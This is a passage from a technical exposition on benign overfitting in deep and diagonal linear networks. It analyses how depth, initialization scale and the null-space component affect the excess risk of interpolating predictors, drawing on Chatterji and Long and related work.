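The minimum-norm interpolator has $\theta_\perp=0$, so the formula gives the bias and variance of plain linear regression. A nonzero $\theta_\perp$ lowers the excess risk if it cancels part of $\eta-\theta^*_\perp$, and otherwise raises it.

Chatterji and Long bound this expression by applying $\|u+v\|^2\le2\|u\|^2+2\|v\|^2$ twice. Up to constants, the excess risk is then at most

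$$\underbrace{\|\theta^*_\perp\|_\Sigma^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\|\eta\|_\Sigma^2}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\|\theta_\perp\|_\Sigma^2}_{\Xi}.$$

The bias and variance are those of the minimum-norm interpolator, and $\Xi$ collects everything that the extra layers add.

We still need to bound $\Xi$ in terms of the ordinary length of $\theta_\perp$. Any vector $v$ in the null space satisfies $X_{\text{top}}v_{\text{top}}=-X_{\text{tail}}v_{\text{tail}}$, where the split into $k$ large directions and a tail is the same as in plain regression. Under the effective-rank condition, the right side has squared length at most about $s_k\|v\|^2$. The left side has squared length about $n\|v_{\text{top}}\|_\Sigma^2$, because $n$ examples are plenty for measuring $k$ directions. So the top part of $v$ adds at most about $(s_k/n)\|v\|^2$ to the risk. The tail adds no more than that, since each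 of its variances is below $s_k/n$.

The ratio $s_k/n$ is the built-in ridge penalty of the minimum-norm interpolator. Here it also bounds, up to a constant factor, the excess risk added per unit of squared null-space length. In the spiked example with 100 training examples and 1,000 inputs, the ratio is about 0.1, so a null-space component of length 1 adds at most a constant times 0.1 to the excess risk.

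This argument covers all null-space vectors at once, so it applies even though $\theta_\perp$ depends on the data. Chatterji and Long take the bound from an earlier paper that applied it to a vector chosen before seeing the data, so their citation alone leaves a small gap.

### How training moves the null-space component

In plain linear regression, gradient descent never changes $\theta_\perp$. With more layers it can. Let $r=X\theta-y$ be the vector of training errors, and let the training loss be $\frac12\|r\|^2$. For layer $j$, let $A_j=W_L\cdots W_{j+1}$ be the product of the layers above it and $B_j=W_{j-1}\cdots W_1$ the product of those below, with $A_L=1$ and $B_1=I$. Then $\theta^\top=A_jW_jB_j$ for each $j$, and gradient flow gives

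$$\frac{dW_j}{dt}=-A_j^\top\,r^\top X\,B_j^\top .$$

Applying the product rule to $\theta^\top=W_L\cdots W_1$ gives the motion of the whole predictor:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sum_{j=1}^{L}\|A_j\|^2\,B_j^\top B_j\,X^\top r .$$

With $L=1$ the right side is $-X^\top r$, which lies in the row space of $X$. The $j=1$ term lies there at any depth. The other $L-1$ terms, with $j\ge2$, multiply $X^\top r$ by $B_j^\top B_j$, which can move it out of the row space.

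To bound the drift, Chatterji and Long assume a number $\Lambda$ such that, at all times in training, the product of the norms of any set of layers stays below $\Lambda$. (The norm of a matrix here is the most by which it can stretch a vector.) Each of the $L-1$ terms then changes the length of $\theta_\perp$ at a rate of at most $\Lambda^2\|X\|\,\|r\|$. Adding them up over time gives

$$\|\theta_\perp(t)\|\le\|\theta_\perp(0)\|+(L-1)\,\Lambda^2\,\|X\|\int_0^t\|r(s)\|\,ds .$$

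The null-space component therefore stays small if it is small at initialization and the network has few layers, has modest weights, and fits the data quickly. For typical data, $\|X\|$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\lambda_1 n}$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest input variance.

Theorem 3.1 combines these pieces. Suppose gradient flow reaches zero training loss and the weights obey the bound $\Lambda$. Suppose also that $n$ is at least a large constant times each of $k$, $\log(1/\delta)$ and the effective rank $r_0$, which is the total input variance divided by $\lambda_1$. Then, with probability at least $1-c\delta$ for a constant $c$, and treating the noise variance as a constant, the excess risk is at most a constant times

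$$\frac{s_k}{n}\|\theta^*\|^2+\log(1/\delta)\Big(\frac kn+\frac n{R_k}\Big)+\frac{s_k}{n}\|\theta_\perp\|^2 .$$

The theorem is stated with an equals sign, but the proof establishes only an upper bound. The first two terms match the known bounds for plain linear regression. The third grows with depth through the drift bound, but this does not show that deeper networks have higher excess risk, since an upper bound can grow while the risk itself stays the same.

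The drift bound can be very loose. In the example with $x=(2,1)$, take a network with one hidden unit, $f(x)=a\,w^\top x$, and start it at $a=1$ and $w=(0.1,-0.2)$. If the label is 2, the null-space component lengthens by 0.05 during training, while the bound is 1.03.

The looseness comes from ignoring where the null-space component originates. As in a network with one hidden unit, training never changes $W_{1,\perp}$, the part of $W_1$ orthogonal to the training inputs. Only the layers above it change:

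$$\theta_\perp(t)^\top=W_L(t)\cdots W_2(t)\,W_{1,\perp}(0).$$

If the first layer starts at zero, $\theta_\perp$ stays zero throughout training, and a network of any depth that fits the data ends at the minimum-norm interpolator. Chatterji and Long use this structure in a companion theorem for random initialization, where starting with a small first layer makes $\Xi$ small.

### Is the conditional variance really the same?

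Chatterji and Long conclude that deep linear networks have "exactly the same conditional variance" as the minimum-norm interpolator, so depth does not reduce the effect of noise on the excess risk. They argue that the variance depends only on the row-space component, which all interpolators share.

The claim about conditional variance would follow if the null-space component $\theta_\perp$ did not depend on the label noise, but it does, because the layers above the first train on noisy labels. The theorem still holds if "variance" means the variance of $\hat\theta$ alone, since its proof does not need independence. The inequality that separates the three terms holds for every draw of the noise, so any noise that gets into $\theta_\perp$ is counted in $\Xi$. The drift bound also includes this noise, because its integral runs over training errors that contain it. But the usual definition of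 variance counts all the scatter that comes from redrawing the noise, and under that definition the claim about conditional variance is false.

The two interpolators in the example show the difference:

| Interpolator | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm, $(0.4,0.2)y$ | 0.05 | $0.20\,\sigma^2$ | $0.05+0.20\,\sigma^2$ |
| Sparse, $(0.5,0)y$ | 0 | $0.25\,\sigma^2$ | $0.25\,\sigma^2$ |

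The null-space component of the sparse interpolator is $(0.1,-0.2)(1+\varepsilon)$. Its average, $(0.1,-0.2)$, is the part of the true coefficients that the minimum-norm interpolator omits, so the bias disappears. Its random part, $(0.1,-0.2)\varepsilon$, adds $0.05\sigma^2$ to the variance. Although both interpolators have the same row-space component, the sparse one has lower excess risk when $\sigma^2<1$, equal excess risk at $\sigma^2=1$, and higher excess risk when $\sigma^2>1$.

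Training a diagonal linear network can produce the sparse solution. Such a network gives each input its own chain of weights, so with $D$ layers the coefficient of input $i$ is $u_i^D-v_i^D$. Training rescales the gradient separately for each coefficient, which moves the predictor out of the row space even if it starts at zero. The null-space component here comes entirely from the labels. Chatterji and Long's equation for the product matrix assumes that every entry of every weight matrix is free to change, so it doesn't cover these networks. Lemma 4.1 and the exact formula for the risk still apply.

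In diagonal networks, the depth $D$ affects how close training gets to the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute values. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, prove tight bounds on this distance when every $u_i^D$ and $v_i^D$ starts at the same small value $\tau$. The distance shrinks in proportion to $\tau$ for $D\ge3$ and like $\tau^{1-\varrho}$ for $D=2$, where $\varrho$ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the data.

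In the example $\varrho=1/2$, so with two layers the distance shrinks only like $\sqrt\tau$. With a label of 1, the sparse solution has a second coefficient of 0, and the minimum-norm interpolator has 0.2. The second coefficient after training is:

| Starting value $\tau$ | $D=2$ | $D=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.067 | 0.035 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0070 | 0.0006 |

*Closed-form $\ell_r$ norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (2025) also finds that deeper diagonal networks switch faster from the minimum-norm solution to the sparse one as the initial weights shrink.

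In Matt and Stöger's simulations with noisy labels, $\varrho$ was close to 1, so two-layer networks approached the sparse solution very slowly and deeper ones did much better. Matt and Stöger suggest that depth may therefore improve generalisation. But getting closer to the sparse interpolator can also make generalisation worse, because such interpolators overfit pure noise, according to a theorem in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019).

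### How much room is there to hide noise better?

Sharing a row-space component with $\hat\theta$ puts surprisingly little limit on how well an interpolator can hide noise. Suppose someone knew $\theta^*$ and $\Sigma$ and chose the null-space component to minimise the excess risk. For Gaussian inputs, the average excess risk would be

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n-1}.$$

No interpolator can have lower excess risk on average. In the spiked example with $n=100$, $d=1{,}000$ and $\sigma^2=1$, this minimum is 0.11, compared with 0.21 for the minimum-norm interpolator, of which 0.20 is variance. Nearly half of that variance is therefore avoidable without giving up the perfect fit. The ideal null-space component depends on the noise $\eta$ and offsets some of the harm the noise does in high-variance directions.

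So Lemma 4.1 cannot by itself explain why depth fails to hide noise. A better explanation is that an ordinary fully connected network cannot learn the useful null-space component, because its null-space component is a fixed random matrix, $W_{1,\perp}(0)$, multiplied by the trained later layers.

This leads to a simple proof that random starts don't help on average. The training inputs reach the later layers only through the product $XW_1^\top$, to which $W_{1,\perp}$ contributes nothing. Now replace $W_{1,\perp}(0)$ with its negative and train again. Every layer follows the same path as before, except that $W_{1,\perp}$ has the opposite sign, so the trained network has the same row-space component and the opposite $\theta_\perp$. Averaging the excess risks of these two networks cancels the cross terms and leaves

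$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma^2+\|\theta_\perp\|_\Sigma^2 .$$

The first term is the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator. If the first layer is initialized with independent Gaussian entries, the two initializations are equally likely, so for any training set, depth and width, the excess risk averaged over the random initialization is at least that of the minimum-norm interpolator. This holds even though the null-space component carries noise.

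Chatterji, Long and Bartlett (2021), in *The Interplay Between Implicit Bias and Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, had proved a lower bound of this kind for two-layer networks whose layers start balanced, meaning that $W_1W_1^\top=W_2^\top W_2$. Chatterji and Long left a lower bound for deeper networks to future work. They wrote that, from their proofs, it "appears" that depth can promote benign overfitting only if the network's starting function already approximates the true one.

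### When the start resembles the target

The one-hidden-unit network shows how a good initialization helps. Its starting coefficients, $a\,w=(0.1,-0.2)$, are exactly the null-space component that the minimum-norm interpolator misses. Suppose the noise is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so $\sigma^2=1$ and the label is 2 or 0. If the label is 0, the starting function already fits it and training changes nothing. If the label is 2, $a$ rises from 1 to 1.23, which multiplies the null-space component by 1.23.

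| Start | Average excess risk |
|---|---|
| $w=(0.1,-0.2)$ | 0.201 |
| $w=(-0.1,0.2)$ | 0.425 |
| Average of the two | 0.313 |
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.250 |

An initialization close to the target removes almost all the bias, but its mirror image raises the excess risk by far more than the good initialization lowers it. With a thousand inputs, a random initialization would hardly ever resemble the target.

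Even a perfect guess needs the right scale, because noise stretches it. In a balanced two-layer network, the null-space component grows by the square root of the factor by which the whole coefficient vector grows:

$$\theta_\perp=\sqrt{\frac{\|\theta\|}{\|\theta(0)\|}}\;\theta_\perp(0).$$

Chatterji and colleagues give a version of this rule, but their printed version is smaller by a constant factor. That cannot be right, because the rule would then change the null-space component even when the starting function fits every label and training does nothing. They also showed that when overfitting is benign, the noise largely determines the final length of $\hat\theta$. Fitting the noise adds about $\sigma^2n/s_k$ to its squared length.

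In the spiked example with 1,000 inputs and $\sigma^2=1$, noise adds about 10 to the squared length of the trained coefficient vector, while the true coefficients add at most 1. The trained vector therefore has a length of about 3.3, compared with about 1 without noise. If the network starts exactly at $\theta^*$, which has length 1, training multiplies its null-space component by about 1.8. This overshoots the true component and leaves about 70% of the squared bias. Starting at about $0.3\,\theta^*$ would remove nearly all of the squared bias.

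Chatterji and colleagues point out that choosing this scale requires knowing $\sigma$, $s_k$ and $n$. Their bound for two-layer networks therefore replaces $\|\theta^*\|^2$ in the bias with the squared distance between $\theta^*$ and a rescaled starting vector. A separate term, also called $\Xi$, contains the random fluctuations of the stretching factor and, again, the noise outside the row space.

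### Losses other than squared error

Lemma 4.1 requires only a perfect fit, so it also applies to other regression losses that are zero only when the prediction equals the label, such as absolute error. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) proves that a one-layer model trained from zero on such a loss still ends at the minimum-norm interpolator, provided that training drives the loss to zero. In a deep linear network, the row-space component is also the same for all these losses. The sign-flip argument still holds because it does not depend on the form of the loss. However, the choice of loss can change the path of the later layers, and with it the size of $\theta_\perp$.

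The choice of loss matters more when it also defines what counts as a good prediction. Shamir argues that the interpolator is the same whichever loss is used to judge it, so it cannot be near-optimal for all of them. For example, if the noise is $+4$ with probability 0.2 and $-1$ otherwise, its mean is 0 and its median is $-1$. A benign interpolator learns the mean, which is best for squared error. Its average absolute error on new data is 1.6, but predicting the median would give 1.0. More data won't close this gap, and neither will more layers if they leave the predictor near the minimum-norm interpolator.

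Classification is different because the usual loss, the logistic loss, never reaches zero. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, it keeps falling as the predictions grow, so the weights grow without bound and only the direction of $\theta$ converges. Lemma 4.1 no longer applies because the network never fits particular target values.

Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, studied data that a linear function can separate perfectly. They proved that each layer tends to a rank-one matrix, that neighbouring layers align, and that the product of the layers converges in direction to the maximum-margin predictor, which separates the classes with the widest gap. A one-layer model converges to the same direction. The theorem assumes that the initial loss is no higher than that of always predicting zero, and that the training points on the edge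 of the gap span the same space as the whole data set.

In classification, the initial weights lose their influence because the null-space component of the first layer, $W_{1,\perp}$, stays fixed while the rest of the layer grows without limit. The contribution of $W_{1,\perp}$ to the predictor's direction therefore tends to zero. In regression, the weights stop growing once the network fits the labels, so that contribution remains.

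Chatterji and Long suggested the softmax loss, which extends the logistic loss to several classes, as a natural setting for studying whether depth affects noise fitting. For two classes, Ji and Telgarsky's theorem implies that any such effect must appear before training converges. Shamir found that overfitting is benign more often in classification than in regression, but he attributes this to the maximum-margin predictor, which training a single linear layer already produces.

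## How does the starting scale of the weights change the result in linear networks?

In a fully connected linear network, smaller starting weights bring the trained predictor closer to the minimum-norm interpolator, and larger random ones usually raise the excess risk. In a diagonal linear network, large starting weights lead to the minimum-norm interpolator and small ones to a sparse interpolator. Reducing the starting scale can therefore have opposite effects in two architectures that compute the same functions.

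### Two layers that start balanced

In a balanced two-layer network with one output, where $W_1W_1^\top=W_2^\top W_2$, the first layer has rank one and both layers have norm $\sqrt{\|\theta(0)\|}$, where $\theta(0)$ is the starting coefficient vector. Chatterji and colleagues begin from a known description of where gradient flow ends. With the constant in the second term corrected, training picks the interpolator that minimises

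$$\|\theta\|^{3/2}-\frac32\,\frac{\theta(0)^\top\theta}{\sqrt{\|\theta(0)\|}}.$$

The first term favours short vectors, and the second favours vectors that point in the same direction as $\theta(0)$. Shrinking $\theta(0)$ by a factor of 100 shrinks the second term by only a factor of 10. As $\theta(0)$ goes to zero, the second term disappears, which leaves the minimum-norm interpolator $\hat\theta$.

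The problem has a closed-form solution. Let $\zeta=\|\theta_\perp(0)\|^2/\|\theta(0)\|$. The null-space component after training has squared length

$$\|\theta_\perp\|^2=\frac{\zeta}{2}\Big(\zeta+\sqrt{\zeta^2+4\|\hat\theta\|^2}\Big),$$

which is about $\zeta\|\hat\theta\|$ for a small start. The added excess risk therefore falls in proportion to the length of $\theta(0)$. In a one-layer model it falls with the square of that length, because training leaves $\theta_\perp$ alone.

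The spiked example with 100 training examples, 1,000 inputs and $\sigma^2=1$ shows how much this matters. A random null-space vector of length 1 adds about 0.011 to the excess risk there, since most null-space directions have variance near 0.01. For a start in a random direction, the average added excess risk is:

| Length of $\theta(0)$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 99 |
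| Two balanced layers | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 89 |

The minimum-norm interpolator already has an excess risk of 0.21, so a starting coefficient vector shorter than 1 adds little in either model. The two-layer network keeps more of a small starting vector than the other model does, because its coefficient vector grows to a length of about 3.3 during training and the null-space component grows with it. When the starting length is above about 10, training shortens the vector, so the two-layer network keeps slightly less.

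Chatterji and colleagues proved that the excess risk goes to zero if $\|\theta(0)\|$ stays bounded and $k/n$, $n/R_k$ and $r_0/n$ all go to zero. Here $r_0$ is the total input variance divided by the largest variance. The condition on $r_0$ is stricter than the one for plain regression, which only restricts the variance in the tail. It comes from the part of the bound that covers random fluctuations in how far training stretches $\theta(0)$. This part is proportional to $\|\theta(0)\|$, so a small enough starting scale makes it negligible.

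### What a random first layer leaves behind

Real networks don't start balanced. Chatterji and Long analysed linear networks whose first and last layers start with independent Gaussian entries, with standard deviations $\alpha$ and $\beta$ respectively. All the middle layers start as the identity matrix.

The first layer matters most because every row of its gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so training never changes $W_{1,\perp}$, the part of the layer orthogonal to those inputs. The final null-space component is therefore $A_1W_{1,\perp}(0)$, where $A_1=W_L\cdots W_2$ is the product of the later layers.

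For Gaussian weights, this gives the exact average cost of a random start. The later layers never receive any information about $W_{1,\perp}(0)$, so the trained $A_1$ is independent of it. Averaging over $W_{1,\perp}(0)$ with everything else fixed gives an excess risk of

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma^2+\alpha^2\,\|A_1\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big((I-P)\Sigma\big).$$

The first term is the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator. The trace is the input variance outside the row space, which is about 9.9 of the total 19.9 in the spiked example. The formula holds for any depth, width and starting scale, as long as training fits the data perfectly, so it bounds the harm from both below and above. Finding the effect of a particular start requires knowing only how large the later layers are after training.

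### The theorem for small first layers

Theorem 3.2 of Chatterji and Long guarantees that training succeeds and limits the size of the later layers. Its definition gives the entries standard deviations $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but its proof uses $\alpha/\sqrt m$ and $\beta/\sqrt m$. The proof's scales therefore measure how much a whole layer stretches a vector. In terms of single entries they are

$$\bar\alpha=\alpha\sqrt m,\qquad \bar\beta=\beta\sqrt m.$$

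For a network with one output, the theorem requires $\bar\alpha\le1$ and a last layer with

$$\bar\beta\;\ge\;c\,\max\left\{1,\;\sqrt{\frac{Ln}{s_k}}\;\lambda_1^{1/4}\Big(\lambda_1^{1/4}\sqrt{\|\theta^*\|}+1\Big)\right\}.$$

With high probability, the excess risk is then at most the known bound for plain regression plus

$$\Xi\le c\,\bar\alpha^2\,\frac{s_k}{n}\left[\bar\beta^2+\frac{(1+L\bar\alpha)^4}{L^2}\cdot\frac{\lambda_1n^2}{s_k^2}\left(\lambda_1\|\theta^*\|^2+1+\frac{\bar\alpha^2\bar\beta^2s_0\log(n/\delta)}{m}\right)\right].$$

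Every term in the bound on $\Xi$ has a factor of $\bar\alpha^2$, so the network's bound approaches the bound for the minimum-norm interpolator as the first layer's scale goes to zero. At $\alpha=0$, the two predictors are identical.

The width must satisfy two conditions. It must be at least a constant times $d+\log(1/\delta)$, so that the random first layer stretches every direction by nearly the same factor. It must also be at least a constant times

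$$\frac{L^2\bar\alpha^2\lambda_1s_0n^2\log(n/\delta)}{\bar\beta^2s_k^2},$$

which keeps the starting function, and with it the starting loss, small enough for fast training. The second condition disappears as $\bar\alpha\to0$, but the first remains. The theorem therefore doesn't cover networks narrower than the input.

For the spiked model, Chatterji and Long show that suitable initialization scales $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give linear networks of any depth the same bound as plain regression, so overfitting is benign under the same conditions.

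### Does more depth make the start matter more?

Depth affects the bound on $\Xi$ through the factor $(1+L\bar\alpha)^4/L^2$, which falls with depth until $L=1/\bar\alpha$ and then rises, and through the smallest allowed $\bar\beta^2$, which grows in proportion to $L$. The table shows both effects in the spiked example with $\bar\alpha=0.1$ and the smallest allowed last layer. It sets every unknown constant to 1 and ignores the term divided by $m$, so only the trends are meaningful.

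| Depth $L$ | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term with $\bar\beta^2$ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Term with $(1+L\bar\alpha)^4/L^2$ | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The second row turns out to be unnecessary. The proof shows that each layer moves by less than $1/(2L)$ during training, so the trained $A_1$ has norm at most a constant times $\bar\beta$. The null-space component is $A_1W_{1,\perp}(0)$, and $W_{1,\perp}(0)$ has norm at most $2\bar\alpha$. Multiplying the two gives

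$$\Xi\le c\,\bar\alpha^2\bar\beta^2\,\frac{s_k}{n},$$

which depends on depth only through the required size of the last layer.

That requirement comes from the method of proof. The proof keeps each middle layer within $1/(2L)$ of the identity so that the product of many layers cannot stretch its input much. A larger last layer makes the loss fall faster, so the other layers have less time to move. Doubling the depth halves the allowed movement, so $\bar\beta^2$ must double. Chatterji and Long say it is unclear whether the condition can be relaxed. Since the middle layers hardly change, the theorem describes training close to the lazy regime, even when the tiny first layer grows to many times its initial size.

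At the opposite extreme, every layer starts close to zero. Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, proved that training from a small random start produces layers that are nearly rank one, aligned with their neighbours and of nearly equal norm. Their main result assumes more examples than inputs, where every perfect fit is the same function, and leaves the overparameterised case to future work. The mechanism is more general, because gradient flow keeps $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}-W_jW_j^\top$ constant, so layers that start near zero stay nearly balanced.

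If training reaches a perfect fit from such a start, each layer ends with norm about $\|\hat\theta\|^{1/L}$, and $\|A_1\|^2$ is about $\|\hat\theta\|^{2-2/L}$. In the spiked example, $\|\hat\theta\|\approx3.3$, so $\|A_1\|^2$ is about 3.3 for two layers and 4.9 for three, and it can't exceed 11 at any depth. For the same small $\alpha$, adding layers beyond two therefore raises the excess risk from the random start by a factor of at most 3.3. If $\|\hat\theta\|$ were below 1, adding layers would lower it.

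Wendin and Altafini trained a five-layer linear network with 11 inputs and 4 outputs, starting from weights near zero. The singular values of the overall map grew one at a time, from largest to smallest, so stopping early would give a low-rank predictor. They did not see the same low-rank structure in the weights when the starting weights were larger. At interpolation, however, the null-space component is still $A_1W_{1,\perp}(0)$, so as the starting weights shrink to zero, the solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolator, whatever its rank.

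### What the simulations found, and why a small last layer also works

Chatterji and Long tested these predictions on three-layer linear networks with 100 training examples and three outputs. Ten input directions had variance 1 and the rest 0.01. The noise variance was 1 for each output, and the true coefficient matrix had norm 1 and a random direction. The hidden width was ten times the number of inputs and outputs combined, and gradient descent ran until the training loss fell below $10^{-7}$.

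They varied the scale of one outer layer while the entries of the other had variance 1, and averaged 20 runs for each setting. The excess risk rose with the scale of either layer. When either scale was close to zero, the predictor was close to the minimum-norm interpolator. (In ReLU networks only the first layer's scale had a clear effect.)

Theorem 3.2 explains the result for a small first layer but not for a small last layer, because its bound requires a large $\bar\beta$. Chatterji and Long wrote that they did not know how to prove the limit $\beta\to0$ in general.

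Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* that training a two-layer linear network ends exactly at the minimum-norm interpolator if the initial weights satisfy two conditions. The first is that the starting function has no null-space component. The second is that the hidden representations $W_1u$ and $W_1v$ are orthogonal for every vector $u$ in the row space and every $v$ in the null space.

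Setting the last layer to zero satisfies the condition on the starting function but does not help satisfy the one on hidden representations. If a network has a single hidden unit whose output weight starts at zero and whose input weights have a null-space part, the output weight must grow to fit the label, and it multiplies the null-space part as it grows. With many random hidden units, however, $W_1u$ and $W_1v$ are nearly orthogonal, so the contributions from different units mostly cancel.

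Min and colleagues turned this into a bound for wide networks. If the entries of both layers start with standard deviation $1/\sqrt m$, the trained network is within a constant times $1/\sqrt m$ of the minimum-norm interpolator. The constant grows exponentially with the size of the labels, so the bound gives the right trend but is little help in estimating the distance for any particular network.

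The exact formula for the average gives a sharper estimate. Suppose the last layer starts at zero and the first layer is large enough that it barely moves. Training then amounts to regression on $m$ random features, and the trained last layer satisfies

$$\|A_1\|^2\approx\frac{\|\hat\theta\|^2}{\alpha^2(m-n-1)}.$$

Multiplying by $\alpha^2$ cancels the scale of the first layer, so the added excess risk is

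$$\frac{\|\hat\theta\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big((I-P)\Sigma\big)}{m-n-1}.$$

With 1,000 inputs, the simulated networks had a hidden width of 10,030. The formula then gives a gap of about 0.03 for the three outputs together, which is easy to miss on a plot because it is 5% of the minimum-norm interpolator's excess risk of 0.61. At a hidden width of 1,000, the gap would be about 0.33, more than half of that excess risk. The formula should nearly hold for three layers too, since the middle layer starts at the identity and hardly moves.

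Shrinking only the last layer doesn't take a network of fixed width all the way to the minimum-norm interpolator. The simulated networks come close to it because they are wide. If the first layer starts at zero, the network reaches it at any width that lets it fit the data. Starting both layers at zero fails because every gradient is then zero and the weights never change.

### Diagonal networks: from Euclidean to sparse

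In a diagonal linear network with $D$ layers, the coefficient of input $i$ is $u_i^D-v_i^D$. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ start equal, the starting function is zero at every scale, so the starting scale affects the result only by changing how training moves the coefficients.

The two-layer case shows how. Let every $u_i^2$ and $v_i^2$ start at $\tau$. The gradient of $u_i$ is proportional to $u_i$ itself, so gradient flow multiplies each weight by the exponential of its accumulated gradient. The coefficients are then

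$$\theta_i=2\tau\sinh(g_i),$$

where the vector $g$ is a combination of training inputs. If $\tau$ is large compared with the coefficients, the $g_i$ stay small and $\sinh(g_i)\approx g_i$. The coefficient vector then lies in the row space, which makes it the minimum-norm interpolator. If $\tau$ is tiny, the $g_i$ must become large, and the exponential turns small differences between them into huge ratios between coefficients. A few inputs end up with nearly all the weight.

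Woodworth and colleagues expressed this as a minimisation problem in 2020. Among all interpolators, training picks the one that minimises

$$\sum_i\left[\theta_i\,\mathrm{arsinh}\!\left(\frac{\theta_i}{2\tau}\right)-\sqrt{\theta_i^2+4\tau^2}\right].$$

For coefficients much smaller than $\tau$, each term is a constant plus $\theta_i^2/(4\tau)$, which is the Euclidean penalty. For coefficients much larger than $\tau$, each term is about $|\theta_i|\log(|\theta_i|/\tau)$. When $\tau$ is extremely small, the logarithm is nearly the same for all large coefficients, so the penalty behaves like the $\ell_1$ penalty, the sum of absolute values. Because the logarithm changes slowly, two-layer networks may need extremely small initial weights to approximate this penalty.

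Matt and Stöger bounded how slowly the result approaches the $\ell_1$ solution as the starting scale shrinks. Their bounds depend on a number $\varrho$, defined so that moving from the $\ell_1$ solution to another interpolator raises the $\ell_1$ norm by at least $1-\varrho$ per unit of weight placed on coefficients that were zero. If $\varrho$ is close to 1, many other interpolators have almost the same $\ell_1$ norm.

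At $\varrho=0.9$, the two-layer rate of $\tau^{1-\varrho}$ means that a tenfold smaller start reduces the distance from the $\ell_1$ solution by only about a fifth. With three or more layers the distance is proportional to $\tau$, multiplied by a factor that depends on depth:

$$h_D(\varrho)=\frac{1}{(1-\varrho)^{D/(D-2)}}-\frac{1}{(1+\varrho)^{D/(D-2)}}.$$

| | $D=3$ | $D=6$ | $D=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
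| $\varrho=0.5$ | 7.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| $\varrho=0.9$ | 1,000 | 31 | 19 |

When $\varrho$ is large, going from three layers to six therefore helps a great deal.

Noise makes $\varrho$ large. Matt and Stöger used 60 examples with 300 Gaussian inputs, of which only five had nonzero true coefficients. Without noise, the $\ell_1$ solution was exactly the true vector. With noise it needed many more nonzero coefficients to fit the labels, and $\varrho$ rose close to 1. (One sentence in their theory section has this the wrong way round.)

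They then measured the distance to the true coefficients when the noise was 3% of the size of the signal. Networks with three or more layers were about as accurate as the $\ell_1$ solution at practical starting scales, while two-layer networks were less accurate even at $\tau=10^{-7}$.

The advantage of depth is even larger in terms of the individual weights, which start at $\tau^{1/D}$. For $\tau=10^{-6}$, each weight starts at 0.001 with two layers, 0.01 with three and 0.22 with nine. Matt and Stöger also list training choices that act like a smaller $\tau$ in these models, including weight normalisation, adding random noise to the labels during training, and using stochastic gradient descent with large steps. The trained network can therefore be sparser than expected from its nominal starting scale.

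### When sparsity helps and when it hurts

The experiment with five relevant inputs favours sparse solutions. It has 60 examples for 300 inputs of equal variance, so the minimum-norm interpolator recovers on average only a fifth of the squared length of the true vector. Without noise, its excess risk is $0.8\|\theta^*\|^2$, while that of the $\ell_1$ solution is zero. A small starting scale is clearly better here, and it remains better with a little noise.

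The comparison reverses when the covariance already lets the minimum-norm interpolator find the signal. Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Foolish Crowds Support Benign Overfitting*, studied Gaussian inputs with a spiked covariance, where $k$ directions have variance 1 and the others a small variance $\epsilon$. The true coefficients are nonzero only on the $k$ large directions, so the target is sparse. Even so, they proved that when the noise is not small compared with the signal, any interpolator with at most $s\ge n$ nonzero coefficients has an excess risk of at least a constant times

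$$\frac{\sigma^2n}{s\,\log^2(3d/s)}.$$

The proof follows the noise. The labels contain noise of total squared size about $\sigma^2n$, and the interpolator has to put it somewhere. Fitting it with the $k$ large directions would distort the signal, so most of it has to go into the tail. A tail vector with $s$ nonzero coefficients can produce a fit of at most about $\sqrt{\epsilon s}\,\log(3d/s)$ times its own length. Its squared length must therefore be at least about $\sigma^2n/(\epsilon s\log^2(3d/s))$. Each unit of squared length adds $\epsilon$ to the excess risk, so $\epsilon$ cancels. Making the tail directions weaker doesn't help a sparse interpolator, because it then needs larger coefficients. (The foolish crowd of the title is the many weak inputs over which a dense interpolator spreads the noise.)

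The minimum-$\ell_1$-norm interpolator has at most $n$ nonzero coefficients, so its excess risk is at least a constant times $\sigma^2/\log^2(3d/n)$. When $k=5$, $d=n^2$, $\epsilon=1/n^2$, and the noise variance and the squared length of the signal are both 1, the excess risk of the minimum-$\ell_2$-norm interpolator is at most a constant times $1/n$. Increasing $n$ from 100 to 10,000 divides this upper bound by 100, but divides the lower bound for the minimum-$\ell_1$-norm interpolator by only about 3. If the noise variance and the squared length of the signal both grow like $\log^2 n$, the excess risk of the minimum-$\ell_2$-norm interpolator still goes to zero, but that of the minimum-$\ell_1$-norm interpolator doesn't.

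A small initial scale can therefore be harmful in diagonal networks. In the spiked example with 1,000 inputs, the minimum-norm interpolator fits the noise with tail coefficients of typically about 0.1. If the signal is spread evenly over the ten large directions, its coefficients in those directions are about 0.3. A two-layer diagonal network with $\tau=10$ would end very near this interpolator, whereas one with $\tau=0.001$ would end closer to the sparse interpolator. A fully connected network trained on the same data needs a small initial scale to reach the minimum-norm interpolator.

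An intermediate scale might combine the advantages of both solutions, but Chatterji and Long left benign overfitting in diagonal networks for future work.

### Norms between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$

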